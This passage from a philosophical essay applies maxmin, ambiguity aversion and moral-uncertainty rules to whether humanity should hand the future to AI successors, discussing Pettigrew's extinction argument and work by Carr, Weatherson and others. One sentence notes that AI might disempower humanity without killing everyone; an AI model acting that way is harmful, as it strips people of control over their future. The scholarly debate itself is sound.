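| Theory held fixed | Human-run future | Handover at the midpoint | Handover, worst case | Choice under maxmin |
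|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | 10 | 18 | 9 | Keep a human-run future |
| Complexity | 10 | 18 | 9 | Keep a human-run future |
| Preference | 10 | 30 | 30 | Hand over |
| Human-centred | 10 | 0 | 0 | Keep a human-run future |

Someone who used the midpoint of the set as a single best guess would hand over under the first three theories. Maxmin reverses two of those choices.

People can't agree on a pessimistic forecast first and argue about value afterwards, because which forecast is worst depends on what they value. The forecast that gives a 0.7 probability that the successors are not conscious is the worst one for a consciousness theorist and the best one for a complexity theorist. Maxmin over facts therefore gives no verdict without a theory of value. Taking the worst case across the theories as well would be a further rule.

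One advantage of using a single theory is that there is no need to compare a 30 on that theory with a 30 on another. Gilboa and Schmeidler's result leaves the unit and zero point of u arbitrary, so doubling every score on the consciousness theory changes 9 against 10 into 18 against 20 without changing the choice.

### What evidence changes

Suppose researchers establish that the successors have at least a 0.5 probability of being conscious, perhaps because the successors closely copy the workings of a human brain. The credal set then excludes every distribution that puts the probability lower. The worst case on the consciousness theory rises to 0.5 × 30 = 15, which beats 10, so people should now hand over. Weaker evidence would also be enough, since any lower limit above one third gives a worst case above 10.

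The same discovery does not change a complexity theorist's worst case. That worst case comes from (0.2, 0.1, 0.7), a distribution that stays in the set because the successors are already very likely conscious under it. To improve the worst case, a complexity theorist needs evidence that the successors' civilisation would be varied.

Evidence can change the choice without changing anyone's best guess. If research ruled out the extremes on both sides and left the probability of S2 between 0.2 and 0.6, the midpoint would still be (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), with an expected value of 18. But the worst case would rise to 12 on both the consciousness theory and the complexity theory, and both verdicts would change. Good news about the top of the range, however, makes no difference. Learning that the probability of consciousness might be as high as 0.99, when people had thought the limit was 0.9, would leave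 the worst case at 9.

Maxmin therefore favours keeping a human-run future if the lower limit on the probability of consciousness is 0.30, and giving it up for ever if the limit is 0.34. It is hard to imagine evidence about machine consciousness that could distinguish the two limits. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Should you go with your best guess?*, defends sets of probabilities on the grounds that any single number would be arbitrary when the considerations conflict. DiGiovanni admits that the edges of a set are somewhat arbitrary too, but replies that a set is still less arbitrary than a precise probability. That may be true of the beliefs, but it doesn't help a maxmin chooser much, because the decision depends entirely on one edge.

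DiGiovanni favours a more permissive rule called maximality, which rules out an act only if some other act has a higher expected value on every distribution in the set. On the consciousness theory, the handover's range of 9 to 27 includes 10, so neither option is better on every distribution and people may choose either. According to the forum post *Summary: Maximal Cluelessness*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen also prefers maximality to maxmin, which he considers extremely restrictive. Under maximality, a small shift in the lower limit can turn a permission to hand over into a requirement, but it can't turn a prohibition into a requirement, as it can under maxmin. However, maximality gives no guidance in the cases where people most want it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that ambiguity-averse rules at least reach a definite verdict.

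### An uncertain human-run future

So far the human-run future's value of 10 has been treated as certain. Suppose instead that its expected value ranges from 5 to 25 on each theory, because wars or dictatorships could make it far worse than people hope and better institutions could make it far better. Its lowest expected value is now 5, below the handover's 9, so maxmin favours the handover on the consciousness and complexity theories as well as on the preference theory. Only the human-centred theorist, who compares 5 with 0, still rejects the handover. Raising the upper limit from 25 to 1,000 would not change any of these verdicts.

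Maxmin gives no special weight to the status quo, though people often associate worst-case reasoning with leaving things as they are. Someone pessimistic enough about human government can use maxmin to argue for replacing humans.

Maxmin finds each option's minimum separately, so the two worst cases it compares may never occur together. Suppose the main danger in a human-run future is that people will mistreat conscious digital minds. The human-run future is then worth 25 when AI systems have only a 0.3 probability of being conscious, and 5 when the probability is 0.9. On the consciousness theory, the handover is worth 9 in the first case and 27 in the second. Maxmin compares 5 with 9, though no distribution gives both values. A chooser who looked at the difference between the options would see a possible loss of 16 from handing over and a possible gain of 22, and might well want more information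 before deciding.

### Extinction as the safe option

The empty universe scores 0 on every theory, so its value is unambiguous. If the risk of a world full of suffering made the worst expected value −2 for the human-run future and −6 for the handover, the empty universe would be the maxmin choice.

In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (2022), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew reaches a similar result without ambiguity. Longtermists think the most urgent priorities are to ensure that the future is long and to make it good, and they usually argue for this from expected value. Pettigrew accepts their account of value for the sake of argument but changes the rule for choosing. He considers four futures and measures their value in years of extraordinarily happy human life.

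| Future | Value | Probability if nobody intervenes |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10^11 | about 0.99 |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million |

A donor can give to a Happy Future Fund or a Quiet End Foundation. The Fund lowers the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000, while the Foundation works for a painless end to humanity and raises that probability by the same amount. The probabilities of the other outcomes rise or fall in proportion. The Happy Future Fund is clearly better by expected value, adding about a billion units.

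Pettigrew then applies the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, which lets people give bad outcomes more weight than their probability and good outcomes less. One way to do this is to raise the probability of getting at least a given value to a power k. With k = 1.5, the long happy future's weight drops from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 32 million, while the long miserable future's weight rises from 1 in 10 million to 1.5 in 10 million. The miserable future now counts nearly five times as much as the happy one. Anything that makes a long future more likely therefore makes things worse, so the donor should choose the Quiet End Foundation. This attitude to risk isn't extreme, since someone who has it would be roughly indifferent between a certain gain of 35 and a 50% chance of gaining 100.

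Pettigrew thinks counting artificial minds doesn't help avoid his conclusion, because they could suffer as well as flourish. He thinks achievements in art and science might help, since a miserable future contains nothing that is bad in the way they are good. But for k = 1.5 his conclusion holds even if such achievements make the happy future two and a half times as valuable, and for k = 1.6 it holds even if they make it eight times as valuable. He does not tell anyone to donate to the Quiet End Foundation. Many readers will take the result to show that one of the premises is false, but he remains agnostic about that.

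Risk aversion differs from ambiguity aversion, since Pettigrew's donor knows all the probabilities, but the mathematics is closely related. Gilboa and Schmeidler point out that for a large class of weighting schemes, a weighted sum of this kind equals the minimum expected value over a set of distributions. Pettigrew's scheme belongs to that class, so his donor ranks the charities exactly as a maxmin chooser would if they replaced each charity's known probabilities with a set of distributions around them. The set represents the donor's caution, not ignorance. A defender of maxmin can therefore reject Pettigrew's conclusion by arguing that only real ignorance justifies using a set, but that defence is weak for the handover, where the ignorance is real.

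Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, reply that extinction is a poor way to avoid a miserable future. People could work directly against the causes of misery, such as permanent totalitarianism, war and factory farming. If this reduced the probability of misery as much as hastening extinction would, it would be better whatever one's attitude to risk, because a happy or middling future is better than none. Hastening extinction might also backfire. Hardly anyone expects all of humanity to stop having children voluntarily, so the realistic means are things like war, engineered pathogens and reckless AI development, which could leave survivors in a worse world. For example, AI might disempower humanity without killing everyone.

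This is a good reply about what to do, but it doesn't change the ranking of outcomes. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh concede that early extinction might still be better than late extinction if those were the only options. Pettigrew also considered a version in which both charities spend some of their money on improving whatever future there is. The Happy Future Fund then quickly overtakes the Quiet End Foundation at k = 1.5, but not at k = 2, even with a much larger improvement. How far direct work solves the problem Pettigrew raises therefore depends on how effective the work is and how cautious people are.

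A further reply concerns the decision theory itself. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine two planets whose civilisations will either both become utopias, with probability 0.7, or both become dystopias. A moderately risk-averse person thinks this gamble worse than extinction on either planet. Humanity can die out now, or wait for a technology that has an even chance of letting it prevent civilisation on the other planet too. With k = 2, a utopia worth 100 and a dystopia worth −100, the risk-weighted value of dying out now is −2 and that of waiting is −15.5. The theory therefore favours dying out now, although waiting seems obviously better because it might stop the second gamble and has no downside. Waiting does worse because it adds a middling outcome, in which both planets are empty, and this reduces the weight on the best outcome more than the weight on the worst. It is hard to trust the theory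 with an irreversible choice if it favours acting before people can prevent what they fear.

Pettigrew has a stronger argument, which is meant to apply even to people who are not risk-averse. He imagines a climber leading seven others on a rope, who must decide without consulting them whether to attempt a dangerous section. Three of the eight would rather descend, and Pettigrew thinks she should descend, because people who choose for others should give extra weight to the more cautious. He concludes that everyone should choose cautiously on behalf of future people, many of whom will probably be cautious. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think a duty not to expose people to serious harm without their consent explains the climbing case better. They add that choices about the future affect which attitudes to risk people will have. This problem would be acute in a handover, because the designers could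 choose the successors' attitudes to risk and then cite those attitudes to justify creating them.

The advice to work directly on the bad futures applies more easily to the handover. When the human-run future ranges from 5 to 25, maxmin ranks it below the handover only because its worst case is below 9. Laws that protected digital minds, or safeguards against dictatorship, might raise that worst case to 10 without improving the best case. On the consciousness and complexity theories, maxmin would then favour keeping a human-run future.

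## Maxmin over theories of value

Maxmin over facts gives no single verdict to someone who finds the consciousness, preference and complexity theories all plausible. They may want to be cautious about theories as well as facts, but at least four rules are cautious in this way, and these rules can give different verdicts on the same handover. The calculations here leave out the human-centred theory, which scores every handover at 0 and would decide any worst-case comparison by itself.

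### Four kinds of caution

Most work on moral uncertainty starts from a rule with no special caution in it. Expected choiceworthiness is an option's value averaged over moral theories, weighted by credence in each:

EC(a) = the sum, over theories t, of c(t) × v(a, t),

where v(a, t) is the value of option a on theory t, and c(t) is the chooser's credence in t. Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, gives the example of a lottery winner with a credence of 0.4 in an impartial theory and 0.6 in a theory that favours family. A gift to an effective malaria charity scores 1,000 on the impartial theory and 40 on the family one. Helping relatives scores 10 and 60. The expected choiceworthiness of the malaria gift is 0.4 × 1,000 + 0.6 × 40 = 424, against 40 for helping relatives, so the winner should give to the charity despite thinking the family theory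 more likely.

The cautious rules are easiest to tell apart when no factual uncertainty remains. Suppose everyone knows that a handover would lead to S2, a rich world whose successors are not conscious. The handover then scores 0 on the consciousness theory and 30 on the preference and complexity theories, while the human-run future scores 10 on all three. With a credence of one third in each theory, the handover's expected choiceworthiness is 20, compared with 10 for the human-run future, so maximizing expected choiceworthiness favors the handover.

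Maxmin over theories ranks each option by its lowest value on any theory the chooser takes seriously:

V(a) = the minimum, over theories t with c(t) above 0, of v(a, t).

Under maxmin, people should keep the human-run future, because its lowest score is 10 and the handover's is 0. Credences only determine which theories are on the list. Once on it, a theory with a credence of one in a million counts as much as one with a credence of 0.9.

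John Rawls defended a similar rule in political philosophy. He argued that people choosing principles for their society, without knowing who they would be in it, should choose the principles that make the worst position as good as possible. The economist John Harsanyi replied that they should maximise expected utility. Dietrich and Jabarian (2021), in *Decision Under Normative Uncertainty*, point out that moral uncertainty has much the same form, because Rawls's and Harsanyi's choosers do not know which values will turn out to be their own.

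Maxmin over credences is for people who cannot settle on one credence for each theory. A set Q of credence functions represents their state of mind, just as the credal set represents ignorance about the successors:

V(a) = the minimum, over credence functions q in Q, of the sum over theories t of q(t) × v(a, t).

Suppose the chooser's credence in the consciousness theory could reasonably range from 0.2 to 0.6, with the rest going to the other two theories. The handover's value then lies between 12 and 24, and since even the worst case of 12 is better than 10, people should hand over. If the upper limit were 0.7, the worst case would be 9 and they should not. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, assume precise credences in moral theories. But they say that people with imprecise ones should depart from expected choiceworthiness in the same way that they would depart from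 expected utility if their credences about facts were imprecise. If that is right, people who accept maxmin over facts should also accept it over moral theories.

Maxmin over scorings applies even to someone who is certain of a single theory, if the theory is too vague to give each outcome an exact score. A complexity theorist may think that knowledge and diversity both matter without there being any exact rate of exchange between them. Several scorings are then faithful to the theory, and the rule is

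V(a) = the minimum, over admissible scorings u of the theory, of u(a).

AI successors might know far more than humans but have fewer ways of life. Handing over to them might score 30 under a theory that weights knowledge heavily and 6 under one that weights diversity heavily. If the human-run future scores 10 under both, maxmin favours keeping it because its lowest score is higher.

Moral risk aversion, finally, uses one credence for each theory but makes bad results count for more:

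V(a) = the sum, over theories t, of c(t) × φ(v(a, t)),

where φ is a concave function, meaning that its curve flattens as value rises, so that a loss subtracts more than an equal gain adds. If φ is the square root and S2 is certain, the handover gets two thirds of √30, or 3.65, and the human-run future gets √10, or 3.16, so people should hand over. With a cube root the figures are 2.07 and 2.15, and the choice reverses, although no credence and no score has changed. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord discuss a different way to be cautious about moral risk, which is to apply Buchak's risk weighting to theories. They think people should do this if and only if it is the right way to treat factual risk.

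Of these four rules, only maxmin over credences is ambiguity averse in Ellsberg's sense. Suppose a chooser has a credence of exactly one third in the preference theory, but their credence in the consciousness theory could be anything from 0 to two thirds. One option is worth 30 if the preference theory is right and 0 otherwise, and another is worth 30 if the consciousness theory is right and 0 otherwise. These options are like Ellsberg's bets on red and on black. Maxmin over credences values them at 10 and 0, so it favours the option with known odds. Maxmin over theories values both at 0. Moral risk aversion requires a single credence in the consciousness theory, and if that is also one third, it values the two options equally.

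If Q contains every possible credence function, maxmin over credences becomes maxmin over theories. Moral risk aversion also approaches maxmin over theories as φ becomes more concave.

Ambiguity aversion can also be part of a moral theory. Jabarian (2020), in *The Moral Burden of Ambiguity Aversion*, criticises one such theory, Thomas Rowe and Alex Voorhoeve's "pluralist egalitarianism under uncertainty", using a two-stage version of Ellsberg's experiment in which the theory seems to recommend the wrong action. Someone could be certain of Rowe and Voorhoeve's theory, and so have no moral uncertainty, but still be averse to ambiguity about facts.

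### Before or after averaging over the facts

Now suppose the facts are uncertain again, with the midpoint distribution (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) over S1, S2 and S3. The handover scores as follows.

| Theory | S1 (0.2) | S2 (0.4) | S3 (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | 30 | 0 | 30 | 18 |
| Preference | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Complexity | 30 | 30 | 0 | 18 |
| Lowest score in the state | 30 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

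"Find the lowest value across the theories" can be read in two ways. A chooser working along the rows finds the handover's expected value under each theory and takes the lowest, which is 18. A chooser working down the columns finds the handover's lowest score in each state and averages those scores by probability, which gives 0.2 × 30 = 6. The human-run future is worth 10 either way, so the first method favours the handover and the second favours keeping human control.

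The column method never gives a higher value than the row method. The lowest score in each state is no higher than any theory's score in that state, so the average of the lowest scores is no higher than any theory's average, including the lowest one.

The handover's expected value is above 10 on all three theories, so a consciousness theorist, a preference theorist and a complexity theorist who accepted the midpoint distribution would all vote for it. But a person who was unsure which of them is right and used the column method would vote against it. It is hard to see how being unsure which theory is right could be a reason to reject an option that all three theorists would choose.

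The column method goes wrong by judging S2 by the consciousness theory and S3 by the complexity theory. The correct theory is presumably the same in every state, and S2 and S3 are not both bad under any of the three. The method gives the handover a value of 6, which is also its value for someone with Faggella's combined criteria. It therefore treats someone undecided between two theories as though they held a third theory that is stricter than either.

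There is still some case for maxmin. A handover is irreversible, and under the midpoint distribution it has a 0.8 probability of producing a future that is worthless according to at least one credible theory. People might care about that directly, especially if they expect to have to justify the result to those who hold the theory. But this concern is about what people can justify to one another, and it would apply even to someone who had no doubt about which theory was right.

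Using the midpoint assumes a precise forecast. If the chooser instead takes the lowest value across both the theories and the whole credal set, the handover is worth 9, so they should keep the human-run future. The consciousness and complexity theories share this worst case. The order of the two minimums makes no difference here, because minimizing over theories first or forecasts first finds the same lowest value.

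Using the full credal set instead of its midpoint leaves the column method's value at 6, because S1 has a probability of 0.2 throughout the set. Evidence about the relative probabilities of S2 and S3 could not change this value. The column method would favour the handover only if the probability of S1 rose above one third.

A chooser with no special caution who gives each theory a credence of one third values AI succession at (18 + 30 + 18) / 3 = 22, and hands over. The same scores can therefore give AI succession a value of 18, 6, 9 or 22, and two of these are below the human-run future's value of 10.

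### Ex ante and ex post

Dietrich and Jabarian have a general model of choice under what they call twofold uncertainty, which covers both facts and values. The model has a set of options, a finite set of theories that each assign every option a value, and a credence in each theory. Each option is a lottery over outcomes. People can evaluate a lottery ex ante, before they know how it turns out, or ex post, by evaluating each possible result and then combining the evaluations. They can take either approach to the facts and either approach to the theories, so expected value has four main versions.

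The difference shows up when theories are themselves averse to risk. Suppose a chooser has a credence of one half in each of two theories, and that each theory values an even chance of 4 or 0 at only 1, although the average is 2. One option, a moral gamble, has a certain outcome, worth 4 on one theory and 0 on the other. The other option is a factual gamble, a fair coin toss between an outcome that both theories value at 4 and an outcome that both value at 0. Each gives the chooser an even chance of ending up with 4 or 0. Dietrich and Jabarian get these values:

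| Version of expected value | Moral gamble | Factual gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (theories ex post, facts ex ante) | 2 | 1 |
| Reverse (theories ex ante, facts ex post) | 1 | 2 |
| Ex post for both | 2 | 2 |
| Ex ante for both | 1 | 1 |

The version philosophers usually have in mind takes the value each theory assigns to the whole option and averages these values. It penalises the factual gamble, because both theories are averse to factual risk, but it is neutral about the moral gamble. In an earlier version of the paper, Dietrich and Jabarian (2018) gave a conditional defence of going ex ante on both, because this respects the risk attitudes the chooser finds credible and does not impose one from outside. The same reasoning raises a difficulty for moral risk aversion as defined above, because someone has to choose between a square root and a cube root, and the theories under consideration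 may have no bearing on that choice.

Dietrich and Jabarian also prove that the different versions of expected value always agree if and only if the chooser is certain that the value of a lottery is the average value of its outcomes. The theories in the handover example all work this way, so the expected value is 22 whether the chooser averages first over facts or first over theories. If the chooser instead takes the minimum over theories, the order can change the result. Dietrich and Jabarian remark that maximin, their name for maxmin over theories, could also have ex ante, ex post and hybrid versions, but they study only expected value.

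Their classification extends to the handover. The row method follows the standard pattern of fixing a theory and leaving the facts open, and it gives 18. The column method follows the reverse pattern of fixing the state and leaving the theory open, and it gives 6. Taking the worst combination of theory and state gives 0, because the handover is worthless on the consciousness theory in at least one state.

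The order of the steps can matter even to someone who averages over the theories, if they use maxmin for the facts. The theorem covers only known probabilities, and its condition fails here because valuing a handover by its worst forecast is different from valuing it by the average of its outcomes. If the chooser takes the worst forecast for each theory first, the handover is worth 9, 30 and 9 on the three theories, and the average is 16. If the chooser averages over the theories first, the worst forecast gives 22. At one end of the credal set the handover is worth 9, 30 and 27 on the three theories, and at the other end 27, 30 and 9, so the average is 22 at both ends and everywhere between.

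The ambiguity disappears because every forecast that lowers the value of handing over on the consciousness theory raises it equally on the complexity theory. Dividing credence between the theories is a hedge, much as the coin toss between two designs was. If the human-run future were worth 20, the chooser would hand over on the second calculation but not on the first.

### Theories without exact scores

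So far every theory has assigned the handover a definite number in each state. In *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*, Jennifer Carr asks what to do when theories don't. She starts with merely ordinal theories, which rank options without specifying how far apart they are. Such theories can't be averaged with others, and Carr doubts that anyone should believe one. An ordinal theory can rank giving $5,000 to a malaria charity above giving $4,999, and giving $4,999 above bombing a school, but it can't imply that the first gap is small and the second enormous.

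Carr thinks it more plausible that the right theory has some of this structure but not enough to fix every number. She represents such a theory by a set of scorings and calls the result imprecise choiceworthiness. She compares a range of scores to the latitude of Chile, for which the best answer is a range, about 17 to 56 degrees south, and not an unknown point within it. To change the scale, a chooser has to stretch or shift all of a theory's scorings together, because changing only one would alter what the set represents.

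Maxmin over scorings handles one theory like this. Carr's question is how to combine several, and she distinguishes two rules that again differ over where to put the minimum. Γ-MaxiMin (gamma-maximin) uses joint scorings, each of which covers all the theories at once. It averages over the theories within each joint scoring and then takes the lowest average:

V(a) = the minimum, over joint scorings u, of the sum over theories t of c(t) × u(a, t).

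Ξ-MaxiMin (xi-maximin) takes each theory's lowest score and then averages:

V(a) = the sum, over theories t, of c(t) × the lowest score that any admissible scoring of t gives a.

Carr's example has two options, A and B, two equally credible theories and two joint scorings.

| Option | Joint scoring | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Average | Lowest average (Γ) | Average of lowest scores (Ξ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
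| A | u1 | 14 | 2 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| | u2 | 4 | 6 | 5 | | |
| B | u1 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| | u2 | 0 | 12 | 6 | | |

Γ-MaxiMin picks B, by 6 to 5. Under Ξ-MaxiMin, A's lowest scores are 4 and 2, which average 3, and B's are 0 and 4, which average 2, so Ξ-MaxiMin picks A.

Carr's main worry is about the joint scorings. In the table, Theory 1's score of 14 for A is paired with Theory 2's score of 2, and the score of 4 is paired with the score of 6. If the pairs were swapped, so that 14 went with 6 and 4 with 2, and likewise for B, the lowest averages would be 3 for A and 2 for B. Γ-MaxiMin would then pick A, even though neither theory has changed and neither determines the pairing.

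She compares an imprecise theory to a committee that reaches a verdict only when every member agrees. A joint scoring would mean that a member of the utilitarian committee also sat on the Kantian committee. But the two theories are rivals, so it is strange for them to share members. Even completely solving the usual problem of comparing theories wouldn't help, because someone could know exactly how the highest and lowest scores of two theories compare without knowing which scoring of one belongs with which scoring of the other.

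Ξ-MaxiMin avoids the problem because it never pairs anything, but it ignores everything except the ends of each range. Carr gives the example of a diner torn between a Taiwanese and an Indian restaurant. One scoring gives them 3 and 1, and another gives them 1 and 3. A dollar off at the Taiwanese restaurant makes it definitely better than the same restaurant at full price, but the diner is still torn between it and the Indian one. Ξ-MaxiMin can't represent this. The two restaurants have the same lowest score at full price, so the discount raises the Taiwanese restaurant's lowest score above the Indian one's, and the rule ranks it higher.

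Another response is to allow every pairing, so that no one has to choose among them. Γ-MaxiMin then gives the same results as Ξ-MaxiMin, because one pairing will always put the lowest scores together. But some of these pairings make no sense. Suppose one theory values only richness, which might be worth anything from 10 to 30 in S1, and another values richness in the same way but adds 5 for consciousness. The handover in S1 is worth 10 to 30 on the first theory and 15 to 35 on the second, and the second value should always be exactly 5 higher than the first. Yet one of the allowed pairings combines 30 on the first theory with 15 on the second. Carr makes this objection with theories about happiness and self-realisation, and it seems decisive.

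It helps only when theories share some content. The consciousness and complexity theories as defined here share none, so if both were imprecise, nothing would determine how to match their scorings.

Carr's preferred solution is to stop treating complete theories as the things people are unsure about. A chooser would instead spread their credence over hypotheses about the option itself, such as that handing over is acceptable but not admirable, that it is definitely worse than that, or that its value is indeterminate in some particular way. The chooser defines these hypotheses by comparison with one another, so there is no hidden fact about how they match. Carr says the gain is conceptual, not technical, and the formal rules can stay as they are. But she notes that one extra joint scoring can turn a forbidden act into a permitted one. Someone who reasons from the consciousness theory or the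 complexity theory would still have to work out which hypotheses it supports, and much of the original difficulty could return then.

### Evidence and argument

Evidence about the successors can change a consciousness theorist's verdict under maxmin over facts, but it has no bearing on whether consciousness is what matters. In the case where S2 is certain, a chooser whose credence in the consciousness theory might be as high as 0.7 values the handover at 9 and rejects it. If a good argument against the theory lowered that upper limit to 0.6, the value would be 12 and the chooser should accept. The argument might start from the theory's awkward implication that S2 is no better than an empty universe.

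Moral argument has less effect on the other rules. An argument can change the verdict of maxmin over theories only by reducing credence in a theory to zero, and few arguments in ethics do that. A range of scorings does not represent ignorance, so there is no correct scoring within it for an argument to identify. A complexity theorist who came to accept an exact exchange rate between knowledge and diversity would have adopted a more specific theory.

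Facts can make the moral question less pressing without answering it. If research showed that the successors would be conscious and their world rich, the handover would be worth 30 on all three theories, and someone completely undecided among them could choose the handover.

People may not always know whether a question calls for empirical or philosophical inquiry. In *Moral Uncertainty*, Sophie is deciding whether to eat chicken. She is certain that she should not eat a person, but unsure whether a chicken is one. She also does not know whether her doubt is about what chickens can experience or about what it takes to be a person. Someone who wonders whether an AI system "really" has interests could easily be in the same position.

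## Whether moral uncertainty justifies worst-case reasoning

The argument for caution about theories of value extends caution about facts and has three premises. First, people who are unsure which moral theory is right should let that doubt affect their choices, much as they would let doubt about the weather affect them. Second, their evidence about moral theories is usually too thin to support exact credences. Third, people with thin evidence may judge each option by the least favourable credences that the evidence allows. If all three are true, someone who accepts maxmin over facts about the successors may also reject a handover because of a theory of value that they think is probably false.

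Even then, the argument supports only maxmin over credences. Thin evidence can still rule out some credences, such as near-certainty in a theory that hardly anyone finds plausible, and maxmin over theories does not account for this.

### Whether moral doubt should affect choice

Makins defends what he calls the Analogical View, that people should treat moral uncertainty roughly as they treat any other kind. He points out that nobody uses one decision theory for the weather and another for elections or financial markets. One possible reason to treat moral uncertainty differently is that moral truths are necessary, so it makes no sense to speak of the chance that a theory is right. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord answer this in *Moral Uncertainty* with a bet that pays a dollar if the thousandth digit of pi is 7. The digit could not have been different, but someone who does not know it should still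 pay up to ten cents for the bet.

They also describe a doctor, Susan, who has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a human called Anne and a chimpanzee called Charlotte. Giving Anne all of it would leave her with a welfare of 50, half that of a healthy person. Giving Charlotte all of it would leave her with 100. If Susan splits it, each will have 49. Susan thinks it equally likely that chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as human welfare. Splitting the drug is slightly wrong on either theory, because it achieves 49 out of a possible 50 on the first and 98 out of a possible 100 on the second. Yet doing anything else seems reckless, which suggests that moral uncertainty affects what she should do.

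Susan's case is awkward for maxmin over theories. Giving Anne everything is worth 50 on both theories, while splitting is worth 49 if chimpanzees don't count. The rule therefore favours giving everything to Anne, even though this achieves half of what is possible if chimpanzees count. Maxmin over credences favours splitting, as long as Susan's lowest credence that chimpanzees count is above about 2 per cent.

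Some philosophers deny that moral doubt should affect choice in this way. Weatherson (2014), in *Running Risks Morally*, compares two people. Carla is baking a cake and is nearly sure that an unmarked bottle holds sweetener, but she remembers keeping arsenic in a similar one. Martha has studied the arguments about eating meat and concluded, though not with certainty, that it is permissible, and the example assumes she is right. It would be seriously wrong for Carla to use the bottle, but Weatherson thinks Martha does nothing wrong if she orders steak, even though tofu would certainly have been permissible.

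Weatherson explains the difference by what would motivate each of them to play safe. Carla would be protecting people who might die. Martha does not value the cow's interests above her dinner, and in the story she has no duty to, so she could choose tofu only out of a wish to do the right thing, whatever that turns out to be. Following the philosopher Michael Smith, he calls this wish a fetish. A good person dives into a river because a child is drowning, and doesn't need the further thought that diving in is right.

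He thinks self-interest works the same way. Bob is nearly sure, and correct, that looking at beautiful things does not in itself make a life go better, and art does not move him. Bob could easily stop at a gallery on his way home in case he is wrong about welfare, but he goes straight home, and this does not seem irrational.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reply that a good person cares both about things like drowning children and about whether their own acts are wrong. Someone who cared about the children but not about acting wrongly would also lack something, because discovering that an act is wrong ought to change what a person cares about. They think Bob's case misleads because spending an hour in a dull gallery is itself a loss. If he had two equally long routes home, and one passed great buildings he had never seen, they say he should take that one. They add the case of Charlie, a hedonist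 who is fairly confident in hedonism but not certain of it. A machine could give him a slightly more pleasant life that was entirely fictional. Accepting seems too risky for him, even if hedonism is in fact true.

Elizabeth Harman questions the analogy by considering blame. Weatherson borrows her example of a father in the 1950s who saves for his son's education but not his daughter's, and sincerely thinks this is right. When he realises his mistake, he should feel guilty, whereas someone who unknowingly took their spouse to a restaurant with contaminated food should be sorry but has no reason for guilt. On Harman's view, believing that a wrong act is required is itself a way of caring too little about what makes it wrong. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord agree that certainty alone does not excuse a wrong, since it would not excuse Hitler. But they think Susan deserves no blame, because she has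 examined all the evidence she can get. Blame is also a separate matter from choice, since even a person who is to blame for their doubts has to act while they have them.

Weatherson's objection is weaker against the handover than against the case of Martha's tofu. He says it does not apply to factual doubts, such as whether an animal has a soul, so it does not count against using maxmin for uncertainty about facts. He also accepts that people can sensibly avoid an act because it might be cowardly or unfair, since these are specific things to care about, unlike rightness in the abstract. Someone unsure about an unfeeling but inventive civilisation is usually in this position, because they care about both experience and discovery but do not know how much each is worth.

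But the objection does apply to a theory that doesn't attract the chooser at all. Weatherson imagines a dean whose ethics committee agrees on every fact about a plan, including that it violates Kant's categorical imperative. A minority concludes that the plan is wrong, because they have an answer to the latest criticisms of Kant. Weatherson thinks the dean should ignore them. Similarly, someone might feel no attraction to the human-centred theory and include it only because clever people hold it. Maxmin over theories could require that person to make an irreversible choice because of that theory, which would be odd.

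A further objection is that people can be unsure which rule to use for moral doubt, as well as which moral theory is true. Weatherson constructs a case in which one option is most likely to be permissible, another has the highest expected moral value, and a person unsure between those two standards settles on a third option that neither favours. Doubts about maxmin could start the same regress, in which each rule for handling doubt can itself be doubted. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord point out that being able to doubt at any level does not mean having doubts at every level at once, and that anyone with a theory of rational choice has this problem. Weatherson concludes that every theory imposes some standard that a person might sincerely reject. The regress is therefore not a special objection to a cautious rule, but the rule's defenders cannot claim that it respects all of a person's doubts.

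### Evidence without frequencies

Enough draws from Ellsberg's urn would reveal how many of its balls are black, but no such record exists for moral theories. Studies of confidence have found that people who say they are 98 per cent certain are wrong about 30 per cent of the time. *Moral Uncertainty* says nobody can directly check fundamental moral beliefs this way, but infers that people are probably overconfident about ethics too, because they are overconfident about almost everything else.

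This lack of a track record makes the limits of a credal set hard to defend, though it might also seem to strengthen the case for caution. If an unknown mixture of balls justifies caution, a subject with no mixture to discover should justify more. But in the case where S2 was certain, the choice depended on whether the highest reasonable credence in the consciousness theory was 0.6 or 0.7, and it is difficult to say what would make either figure correct.

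It also removes the known odds that made Ellsberg's bets attractive, because no theory of value corresponds to the red balls. An option's value avoids depending on unknown credences only if it scores the same whichever theory is right. The human-run future meets this condition in the example only because the table gives it 10 on every theory. If it scored 15 on the complexity theory and 5 on the consciousness theory, its value would be ambiguous too.

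Moral theories may not have probabilities between 0 and 1. Sepielli's *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty* considers the usual accounts of probability. Frequencies do not fit because a basic moral claim is not true on some occasions and false on others, and objective chances do not fit if the claim is necessarily true or necessarily false. Degrees of belief do fit, since people have more confidence in some theories than in others. But Sepielli thinks they are not enough, because a Nazi's great confidence in Nazi morality should not excuse him or settle what he ought to do.

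His solution is to use "epistemic" probabilities. When people say that a candidate will probably win, they express their confidence without describing their own minds, and what they say can be mistaken. Moral claims can work the same way. For example, the doctrine of double effect gives moral weight to the difference between intending a harm and merely foreseeing it. If the doctrine turned out to be false, it would be more likely, though not certain, that one may push a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley.

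A problem remains about what counts as evidence. People give a coin an even chance of landing heads because they ignore facts they can't reach, such as its exact motion in the air. But if people can know every moral truth by reflection, as many philosophers believe, no moral truth seems further out of reach than any other. Sepielli suggests that some moral knowledge is harder to get, but does not develop the idea.

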